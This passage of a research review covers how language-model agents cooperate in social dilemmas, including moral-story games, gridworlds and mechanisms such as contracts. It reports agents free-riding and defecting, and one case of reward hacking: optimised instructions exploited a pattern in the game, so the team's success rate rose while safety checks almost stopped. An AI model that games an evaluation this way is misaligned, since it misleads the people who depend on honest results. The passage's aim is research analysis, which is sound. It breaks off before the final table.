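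Ranking codes by group success deals well with cases like these. The community with the ritual earns 1 point per member and a community without it earns 2, so the ritual should lose wherever groups compete or copy one another. The ranking deals less well with cruel norms. In a group of ten, nine members might help one another and earn 2 points each, while a rule forbids anyone to help the tenth, who earns nothing. The group's average is 1.8 points, so a ranking by average success would prefer this code to a fair one under which all ten earn 1.7. The expected payoff of a random member, which Hutchins uses elsewhere in the essay, is also 1.8.

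The rule against the tenth member might fail Hutchins's Kantian test, since it hinders someone for no good reason, but the group's success gives no grounds for rejecting it. Success also depends on circumstances that seem morally irrelevant. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) placed language-model agents with different moral outlooks in a simulated hunter-gatherer world, and found that which type did best depended partly on how demanding it was to make moral judgements. Making fairness harder does not seem to make cruelty right.

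### MoralSim

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building the moral stakes into the game's story. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) does this with MoralSim, which tests language models in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, both with two players. Each game has a neutral version and three versions with moral stories. In the first story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and share them. In the second, rival AI companies can protect or violate their users' privacy. In the third, rival makers of a household cleaner can pay for safe production or harm the environment.

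In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies split a month's 88 new users evenly, 44 each, if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 users and the other gets 22. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the market to 60 users, or 30 each. The moral choice therefore brings a company fewer users whatever its rival does.

Each model played against an opponent that always cooperated and one that always defected. Half the configurations had a survival condition, under which a player whose earnings fell below 20 in any month went bankrupt and the game ended. Two games, four versions of the story, two opponents and two survival settings make 32 configurations. Backmann and colleagues ran each one five times per model and gave the models no explicit goal.

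They call the cooperation rate a "morality score". In the public goods game, this rate is the average share of the available money that the agent contributes. The table also shows their "opponent alignment" score, which measures how closely the agent's action matches the opponent's previous action.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral stories | Alignment, neutral | Alignment, moral stories |
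|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 63.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 68.1% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 65.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 49.2% | 60.7% |
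| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 50.0% | 55.6% |

The moral stories raised every model's cooperation rate, but no model cooperated consistently. The averages also don't show how abruptly a model's behaviour could change between settings. With an honest partner in the contract story, DeepSeek-R1 reported all its earnings in the public goods game and almost none in the prisoner's dilemma. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may make cheating seem legitimate by listing it as an option. When its rival respected privacy in the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always did the same without the survival condition, but did so 1.7 per cent of the time with it.

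Most models behaved best in the contract story, where cheating hurts only the partner, and worst in the privacy story, where it also hurts the users. Backmann and colleagues point out that the players are partners in the contract story but competitors in the privacy story, which might explain the difference. Whatever the reason, the models behaved worse when outsiders were at risk, which is when cooperating can differ from behaving morally.

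In the prisoner's dilemma without the survival condition, GPT-4o's response to the other player's behaviour seemed to depend on the story. It reported honestly every time to an honest partner but only 6.7 per cent of the time to a cheating one. In the privacy story it did the reverse, respecting privacy 75 per cent of the time when its rival violated it and 40 per cent when its rival did not. That would make moral sense, since a competitor's misconduct is no excuse for harming users. But the 40 per cent comes from only five runs with very different results, so it is weak evidence.

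The alignment score is easy to misread because an agent can score 50 per cent without responding to its opponent. An agent that always defects never matches the cooperative opponent and always matches the defecting one. Qwen always defected in the neutral version, and so scored 50 per cent. An agent that always cooperates would get the same score. Because each opponent always makes the same move, doubling the score (as a fraction) and subtracting one gives approximately the reciprocity index from the second section. Claude's neutral score of 76.4 per cent corresponds to an index of about 0.53, and GPT-4o mini's 44.2 per cent to about −0.12.

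Backmann and colleagues made cooperation the moral option in every story, so their experiment can show that moral language increases cooperation, but not whether a model would refuse to cooperate in something wrong. Adding a story in which two manufacturers have agreed to conceal a dangerous fault would help test this. A model that tries to avoid harming people should break the agreement, while one that simply keeps its promises would stick to it and be scored as more moral under the present scheme.

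The public goods stories also lack the usual reason to contribute, which is that contributing increases the players' combined money. The two players split the contributions equally with nothing added, so a contribution of 93 returns 46.5 to each. Contributing only moves money to the other player, so the payoffs do not create a social dilemma. The only reasons to contribute are generosity and the moral stakes in the story, which arguably makes these stories a better test of morality than of cooperation.

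Newer models have replaced all nine tested, but later experiments also show large differences between models. Affonso measured overall cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 in games without moral stories. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic scenarios built on the prisoner's dilemma and the game of Chicken, with and without explicit payoffs. Showing the payoffs made the models choose the best action for the group 10.6 percentage points less often. The decrease was 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. A moral story may therefore influence some models less when the loss from behaving well is obvious.

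### One act, several motives

An agent that helps a colleague may care about them, expect to benefit, or be following instructions. A high cooperation rate is compatible with all three. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people do in standard games but responded little to incentives, while o3-mini behaved more like an agent that maximises its own payoff.

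One reply is that motives don't matter. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them, and that regulators cannot inspect the thoughts of human executives either. This argument is persuasive for assessing harm that has already happened. But a researcher who wants to predict what an agent will do next needs to know why it cooperated, because an agent that cooperates only out of self-interest may stop when cooperating no longer benefits it.

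*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a game to test this. Moral hazard here means that an agent makes a useful effort while others get most of the benefit. Each of two agents must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or spend k points to find its partner's unsafe option and post a warning.

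In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that checking always led to success, which earned the pair 1 point. The tested agent received a share α of that point, so checking paid only if

α ≥ 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share of at least 45 per cent. At 40 per cent it loses 0.05 by checking, although the pair still gains.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. It never checked when checking would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always checked when checking would raise it by 0.05. When checking was a net loss to the model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still checked in 97.9 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding does not explain the difference. In their written reasons, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave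 priority to protecting the partner.

Sol may have been obedient rather than selfish, because Malenfant gave the agents their own payoffs as the objective. Fable's apparent kindness could also be obedience, if it came from training that puts safety first. The ranking also reversed when two copies of the same model played the full game without scripted partners. At a cost of 0.15, both agents would earn more if both checked than if neither did. Sol checked 98.9 per cent of the time, but Fable checked only 5.6 per cent of the time and usually took its own reward instead.

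Even a perfect team success rate does not prove that anyone helped. When Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 for a higher score, the team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. In the original game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern but kept the new instructions, the success rate fell to 12.5 per cent. When the option with the lowest value was unsafe instead, the team never succeeded.

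## What changes when cooperation is a course of action rather than a single choice?

A player in a payoff-table game cooperates by choosing a single action. People who share a fishery or maintain an irrigation system have to learn how the resource changes, watch what others do and keep to a plan for months, usually without seeing everything that matters. Someone who fails to help may be selfish or may not know how. Researchers cannot use a payoff-table game to distinguish these explanations, because cooperating in it takes no more skill than defecting.

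### From payoff tables to sequential social dilemmas

The usual framework for studying longer courses of action comes from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues' *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They objected that payoff tables treat cooperation as a single act, whereas in real life it is a property of a policy and comes in degrees. Real players also have only partial information and can react to what a partner is starting to do.

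Their framework uses a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, such as the positions of all the players and apples. Each player observes part of that state and chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A player's payoff is the average, over many episodes, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Leibo and colleagues normally set γ to 0.99, which makes a reward 100 steps away worth about 37 per cent of an immediate one. A payoff table is a Markov game with only one state.

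A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies. Pairing policies from these sets gives the four payoffs R, S, T and P. From at least one starting state, they must satisfy

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear).

The stag hunt and the game of Chicken meet these conditions, as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

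### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players move around a map collecting apples worth one point each. An apple grows back some time after a player takes it. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points directly, but the shooter has all the apples while the rival is gone.

The agents were small neural networks that learned to maximise their own reward over 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam while both players were present. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for a long time, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful.

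Because aggression is a matter of degree, the definition needs two thresholds, and policies that fall between them count as neither cooperative nor defecting. In practice, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperative policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defecting policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They then played policies from the two sets against each other, entered the rewards in a 2×2 table, and repeated this until the averages settled. With invented numbers, one player's average payoffs might be:

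| | Rival's policy is peaceful | Rival's policy is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player's policy is peaceful** | R = 300 | S = 100 |
| **Player's policy is aggressive** | T = 350 | P = 200 |

Here R is larger than P and S, and 2R is 600 while T + S is 450. Greed is 50 points and fear is 100, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, as were most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none. A low S could also partly reflect a lack of skill, because agents trained among plentiful apples may have had little practice at dodging.

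In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When either one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Agents hunted together more often when the team reward or the qualifying distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the resulting payoff table was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of Chicken.

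Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder, because hitting a moving rival takes skill, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder, because hunting together takes more coordination than hunting alone. A researcher who had only the payoff tables could not have predicted this difference, because both worlds can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

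Tit for tat sustains cooperation only if players care enough about future rounds, yet in both gridworlds the agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

### Coin Game, Harvest and Cleanup

Three other worlds have become standard, each representing a different way to help or harm others. Coin Game tests whether an agent will hurt a partner for its own gain. Its two players each have a colour. Collecting a coin of one's own colour harms nobody, but collecting one of the partner's colour makes the partner lose points.

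Harvest tests restraint. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which five players collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An apple takes 20 steps on average to regrow with three or more neighbouring apples, 50 with two and 200 with one, if that number stays the same. With none, it never regrows. Every player gains immediately by taking an apple, but a group that strips a patch loses it for the rest of the episode.

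Cleanup tests whether agents will contribute work. Apples grow in an orchard only if a river some distance away is clean enough, and the river starts out too dirty. Cleaning it earns no points, and players who stay in the orchard can eat the apples that grow because others cleaned. In both Harvest and Cleanup, players can also fine one another. The player who imposes the fine loses 1 point, and the player who is fined loses 50.

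Agents trained together may learn to deal only with one another. Melting Pot, a collection of such worlds from 2021, therefore tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners. But training in it is slow without very many processors. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine worlds, most of them derived from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of its coin game took less than three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software. A single copy of a world runs more slowly than the original, so the gain comes from running thousands at once. The speedup makes it much more practical to repeat training with many seeds and settings. *SocialJax* also provides a standard measure of cooperation for each world, such as the number of river tiles cleaned in Cleanup.

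### Schelling diagrams

With five players, a full payoff table would need five dimensions. Hughes and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoffs for cooperating, C(x), and for defecting, D(x), against x, the number of other players who cooperate.

A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, everyone prefers universal cooperation both to universal defection and to cooperating alone. Second, defecting brings a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

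Suppose five players share a river. If 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of them clean it, each player can collect 0, 8, 14, 18, 20 or 20 apples respectively, but each cleaner collects five fewer because cleaning takes time.

| Other players who clean (x) | Payoff for cleaning, C(x) | Payoff for only harvesting, D(x) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | clean |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | clean |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | harvest |
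| 3 | 15 | 18 | harvest |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | harvest |

This dilemma contains greed but no fear. Selfish players would settle on two cleaners, because neither cleaner gains by stopping and none of the other three gains by starting. The group would then earn 60 points, compared with 80 if four players cleaned. With five cleaners it would earn only 75, because the fifth adds nothing, so 100 per cent cooperation is slightly worse than the ideal here.

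In a gridworld, the researcher must first obtain agents that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues changed the environment for some agents, for instance by removing their ability to clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their own. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) prompted each copy of a language model to act either for the whole group or only for its own score.

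These choices may affect which kind of dilemma appears. In the Harvest worlds of *SocialJax*, an agent does better by defecting when few others cooperate (fear), but better by cooperating when everyone else does. In the Harvest world of *OpenSocialJax*, an agent always earns more reward by defecting. The two versions differ in their rules as well as their agents, so we can't tell which causes the difference. In either case, a Schelling diagram describes a world as particular agents play it.

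### Unwilling or unable?

When learning agents leave the river dirty, they may have learned that they get more reward by letting others clean it, or they may never have discovered that cleaning makes apples grow. Changing the incentives might solve the first problem, but the second requires better learning.

One control is to train the same kind of agent with shared rewards. Guo, Shi and colleagues varied how much another player's reward counted relative to an agent's own, from nothing to equal weight. The average returns were:

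| Weight on others' rewards | Cleanup | Harvest (open map) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

The agents could learn to clean, because they did so once the rewards were partly shared. But they did worse in Cleanup with full sharing than with half. Agents that share everything equally have no selfish reason to hold back, so the gap between 970 and 1,780 probably arises because full sharing makes learning harder. When an agent is rewarded every time anyone eats an apple, it is hard to tell which of its actions helped.

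This control still cannot show that the selfish agents knew how to clean and chose not to. In this version of Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. An agent that cleans alone never sees any benefit, so it may not learn what cleaning does.

Another approach is to vary the agents' abilities while keeping them equally selfish. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) placed two agents beside a single patch of apples and rewarded each only for what it ate. Agents trained with either of two standard algorithms kept stripping the patch. Agents that also learned to predict how the world would change left the last apple and waited for more to grow. Restraint was in their own interest, so the other agents' failure looks more like a lack of foresight than selfishness.

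A moral reward can also work partly by making learning easier. Hughes and colleagues gave agents the inequity aversion described earlier, adapted to rewards that arrive at different times. In Cleanup, when the agents disliked being ahead, groups of five learned to have two members clean consistently. This benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for being ahead. The agents still had the same preference, but the penalty came too late for them to learn which behaviour caused the inequality.

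Researchers can also change how hard it is to cooperate. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. This also halves what a player achieves by cleaning, which weakens the incentive, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) instead makes cooperation easy, giving language models a task in which they lose nothing by helping and the best strategy is trivial. A failure to help then can't be explained by a hidden trade-off or by the difficulty of the game.

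Finding a good joint solution does not show that agents would be willing to cooperate, either. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes an automated search for programs that do well together in Cleanup and a second world, and notes that the resulting cooperation comes from optimising all the players jointly and is not an equilibrium among selfish players. Such a search shows what skilled agents could achieve if they wanted to, but they may still defect, for instance because they cannot make credible promises, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out.

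### Current language models in Cleanup and Harvest

Guo, Fang and colleagues tested eight recent language models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, for example, agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. The agents could not talk to each other, but they kept notes between trials. The prompt told each agent that only the apples it ate itself counted towards its score.

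To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, the researchers calculated the effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the work. The result is 5 if everyone cleans equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60 per cent and the others do 10 per cent each, it is 2.5.

This number fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could mean either free-riding or a sensible division of labour. The total amount of cleaning helps distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning a lot and maintained their returns, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. The only exception was the small model Qwen3.5-4B, whose cleaning became more widely shared. Its teams took 324 steps to clear any waste in the first trial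 and an average of 63 in later ones, so they were probably learning to use the tools rather than becoming more cooperative.

In Harvest, every team ate all the apples before the trial ended. The prompt included the rule that a patch eaten bare would never recover, so ignorance of that danger cannot explain the result. Knowing the rewards did not guarantee good play either. Knowledge of what the different apples were worth reached 76 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by the end, but Claude picked 72 per cent of its apples at their most valuable stage and DeepSeek only 37 per cent.

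The most informative comparison is between the same model's behaviour with different partners. Among copies of itself, Claude often waited for apples to regrow, although it did so less in later trials. In a team with four other models, it stopped waiting and wrote in its notes that the apples it left mostly went to others. Claude had already shown that it could hold back, so the change in partners explains this better than a lack of skill. In the mixed Cleanup team, however, Claude took on a growing share of the cleaning while the others did almost none. The river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than it did among its own copies.

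These results come from only three sets of hidden rules per world, and an agent's notes may not give the real cause of its behaviour. As in Malenfant's experiment, a model that pursues its own score may just be following instructions.

### What the extra detail costs

Leibo and colleagues accept that a more realistic model is not automatically better, and that the simpler one is preferable if both lead to the same conclusions. Their result on network size justifies the extra detail, because that result depends on how hard each policy is to learn. Specialisation is another good reason to use a gridworld, since a single choice between cooperating and defecting leaves little room for it. But a researcher who only wants to know whether an agent returns favours would gain little from a gridworld.

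The main drawback of studying cooperation as a course of action is that behaviour becomes much harder to interpret. A researcher can read all sixteen non-random policies open to an agent that remembers one round of a prisoner's dilemma. A neural network's policy in Harvest is far too large to read, so researchers rely on summary measures, which can mislead. *SocialJax* measures cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. Agents trained to be fully altruistic sometimes left apples for others, but nobody picked them. These agents scored well on the measure, but their average return on the open map was 255, compared with 420 for agents with fully shared rewards.

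Agents can also reach a good outcome for the group by attacking each other. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), earlier work on Harvest found that learning agents eventually preserved the apples by using a beam to remove competitors, which left fewer agents to eat them. Something similar may have helped the far-sighted agents of Ríos and colleagues, which could also fire at each other and had learned to predict such attacks.

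Environments with the same name can have different incentives. In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup, an agent gives up only time when it cleans, but in the version used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), it also loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. An agent that cleans less in the second version may be just as willing to help.

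## How do language-model agents behave in small social dilemmas?

Research on this question usually starts from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round after its partner defected once. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated between the two options. It coordinated better when asked to predict the partner's move before making its own.

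### Do they reciprocate?

Game theorists call GPT-4's unforgiving rule grim trigger. An agent that follows it clearly responds to its partner, but in thirty rounds against a random partner it would score only about 0.07 on the reciprocity index from the second section. The partner's first defection usually comes early, so the agent cooperates after only about one of the partner's fourteen or fifteen cooperative moves. A low index can therefore mean either that an agent never forgives or that it ignores its partner.

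Later models vary widely on this measure, as Affonso's results showed. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured reciprocity in another way, by telling an agent the others' average contribution to a public good and asking for its own. People who reciprocate in such tests contribute an extra 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others. Teo tested models from one older open family, Qwen 2.5, and the response grew with the size of the model:

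| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra tokens contributed per extra token from others |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.12–0.23 |
| 7 | 0.25–0.34 |
| 32 | 0.47–0.70 |

The ranges cover five temperature settings. On this test the largest model looks much like a human reciprocator. However, it was answering a question about a stated average and had no history with these partners.

### Do they adapt to the situation?

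*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests whether agents respond to the stakes. In its game, described earlier, six players with 40 units each must bring a pool to 120 or face a catastrophe that, with probability p, wipes out whatever they kept. If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain, while if nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal when p is one half, so a group interested only in its average payoff should contribute nothing when p is lower and meet the target when p is higher.

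The table shows the average contribution per player in groups of six copies of one model. For the last three columns, the prompt had neutral wording and included a statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

| Model | Usual prompt, p = 0 | Usual prompt, p = 0.1 and 0.9 combined | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
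| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, every model except Grok contributed almost exactly the same amount at risks below 0.5 as at risks above it. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1. A strong aversion to ending up with nothing could justify contributing 20 units at low risk, but not at zero risk. Once the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk, but only Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

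When asked separately which plan would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly gave the right answer for each risk, yet they contributed the same amount when they played. Ignorance of the odds therefore does not fully explain this behaviour.

The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. When partners were scripted to contribute fixed amounts, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk explained at most 5 per cent. But the models played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the equal share. Qwen and Grok also kept contributing after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these wasted contributions.

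Grok's groups always reached the target, but they overpaid so heavily that they lost 80 per cent of the best possible payoff. Qwen's players typically paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

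Teo proposes that models play this rigidly because they associate a certain depth of reasoning with a type of game and stick to it throughout. The idea comes from level-k theory, in which a level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level-0 players, and so on. In a "beauty contest", players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 chooses 33.3 and level 2 chooses 22.2. Human guesses spread over several levels and average about 37, while each Qwen model mostly chose one or two numbers.

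The evidence that larger models reason more deeply in the beauty contest is weak. Teo finds that guesses fall as model size increases, but only after excluding two of the six models. The remaining four would be in the right order by chance one time in 24. One of the excluded models is the largest, which guessed 44.4 at every temperature. That guess doesn't match any level of reasoning and is closer to level 0 than to level 1.

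Teo's other test is a ten-round public goods game for four players. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Teo concludes that the agents do not revise their beliefs about one another. But the agents in each group had the same settings, and identical agents can reciprocate without changing their contributions. If each contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each stays at 10. Human groups usually include some free-riders, who lead the reciprocators to contribute less. Groups with some scripted free-riders would therefore better test whether the agents revise their beliefs.

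Evidence from how the game ends gives Teo's explanation stronger support. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, so it responded to the general type of game. But at four of the five temperatures, it did not cut its contribution in an announced last round. Some newer models do react to the last round, including Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games and Qwen3-235B in the collective-risk game. However, Qwen3-235B skipped its last payment as often when the group needed the money as when it did not, which looks more like a last-round habit than a calculation.

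### Which mechanisms raise cooperation?

A system designer can change the rules of the game instead of changing the agents. Tewolde and colleagues compared four such rule changes, using six models and four games. Two of the games are the three-player public goods game from the first section and a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that many points. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If one seller chooses 5, the other earns 6 points by choosing 4 but only 5 by matching. The same reasoning applies at each lower price until both sellers choose 2.

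In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first player invests and the second shares, each earns 10. If the second keeps the returns instead, the investor gets nothing and the second player gets 20. Because the second player earns more by keeping the returns, the first has good reason not to invest. If the first doesn't invest, each gets 4.

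The four mechanisms work as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds. Tit for tat needs a probability of only one half in this prisoner's dilemma.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see each new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of the people that partner had met, which an observer needs in order to recognise a justified refusal.
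- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them. A good plan cooperates if everyone delegates and defects on behalf of the delegators if anyone does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to such a mediator never earns less than choosing for oneself.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on binding payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a defector must pay a cooperating partner 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 1, so cooperation is better in both cases.

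The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make cooperation an equilibrium if future rounds are likely enough, although universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The table converts their average payoffs into a percentage of the possible gain, where 0 is universal defection and 100 is full cooperation.

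| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 |

In the trust game, the two players' combined payoff is 20 whenever the first player invests, whether or not the second shares. A high combined payoff therefore means that the first players invested, but they may still have lost everything.

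Contracts have the clearest advantage in the public goods game, where each player's payoff depends on two others. A good contract makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do, and 94 per cent of the contracts proposed in that game achieved this. When the game is repeated, an agent can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before they had seen any other player defect.

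Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and giving the agents more information made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. These agents received only raw histories and each had to judge them independently, so a public rule such as stern judging might have helped.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, cooperation almost vanished. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the population came within 1 per cent of the full gain. Selection for self-interest therefore supported cooperation when the rules made cooperating profitable. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single pairing.

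*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compares letting agents talk with teaching them lessons from other games, two interventions that need no binding agreement. In a stag hunt with four different models, no agent hunted the stag when they could not communicate, but they hunted it 96.7 per cent of the time when each could first send a single word. Hunting the stag is an agent's best choice if everyone else does it, so each agent needs only reassurance that the others will. A promise has less force in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where an agent does better by defecting even if its partner keeps their word. Tewolde and colleagues left communication out of their comparison for this reason.

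Talk had a less favourable effect in a ten-round public goods game where players could pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who announced their cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and payoffs from 458 to 480. But if four players split the pool equally, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token in full to its owner, so players lose nothing by contributing and the result is weak evidence about social dilemmas.

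Agents played two versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a short public goods game before the ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which was added to the agents' next prompts. These agents earned 154 tokens in the final game, while agents with no preparation earned 212. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same games but replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as considering the options carefully, the agents earned 251, so the written lessons caused the drop in earnings. The lessons came mostly from short games in which defection is the equilibrium, and many agents then treated betrayal as inevitable in the longer game. Lessons from a stag hunt might have had the opposite effect.

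### What happens in large groups?

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the expense of prompting hundreds of agents in every round by having each model describe strategies in words and turn them into programs, which then played one another. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game when told to serve the group and 512 when told to be selfish. The three games were a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which at least half of the players had to contribute, and a game with a shared resource that regrew if players limited their harvests. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated, so it could not single out a free-rider.

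Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and a type of instruction and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. The table shows the final populations. Welfare is scaled from 0, the worst possible total payoff, to 100, the best.

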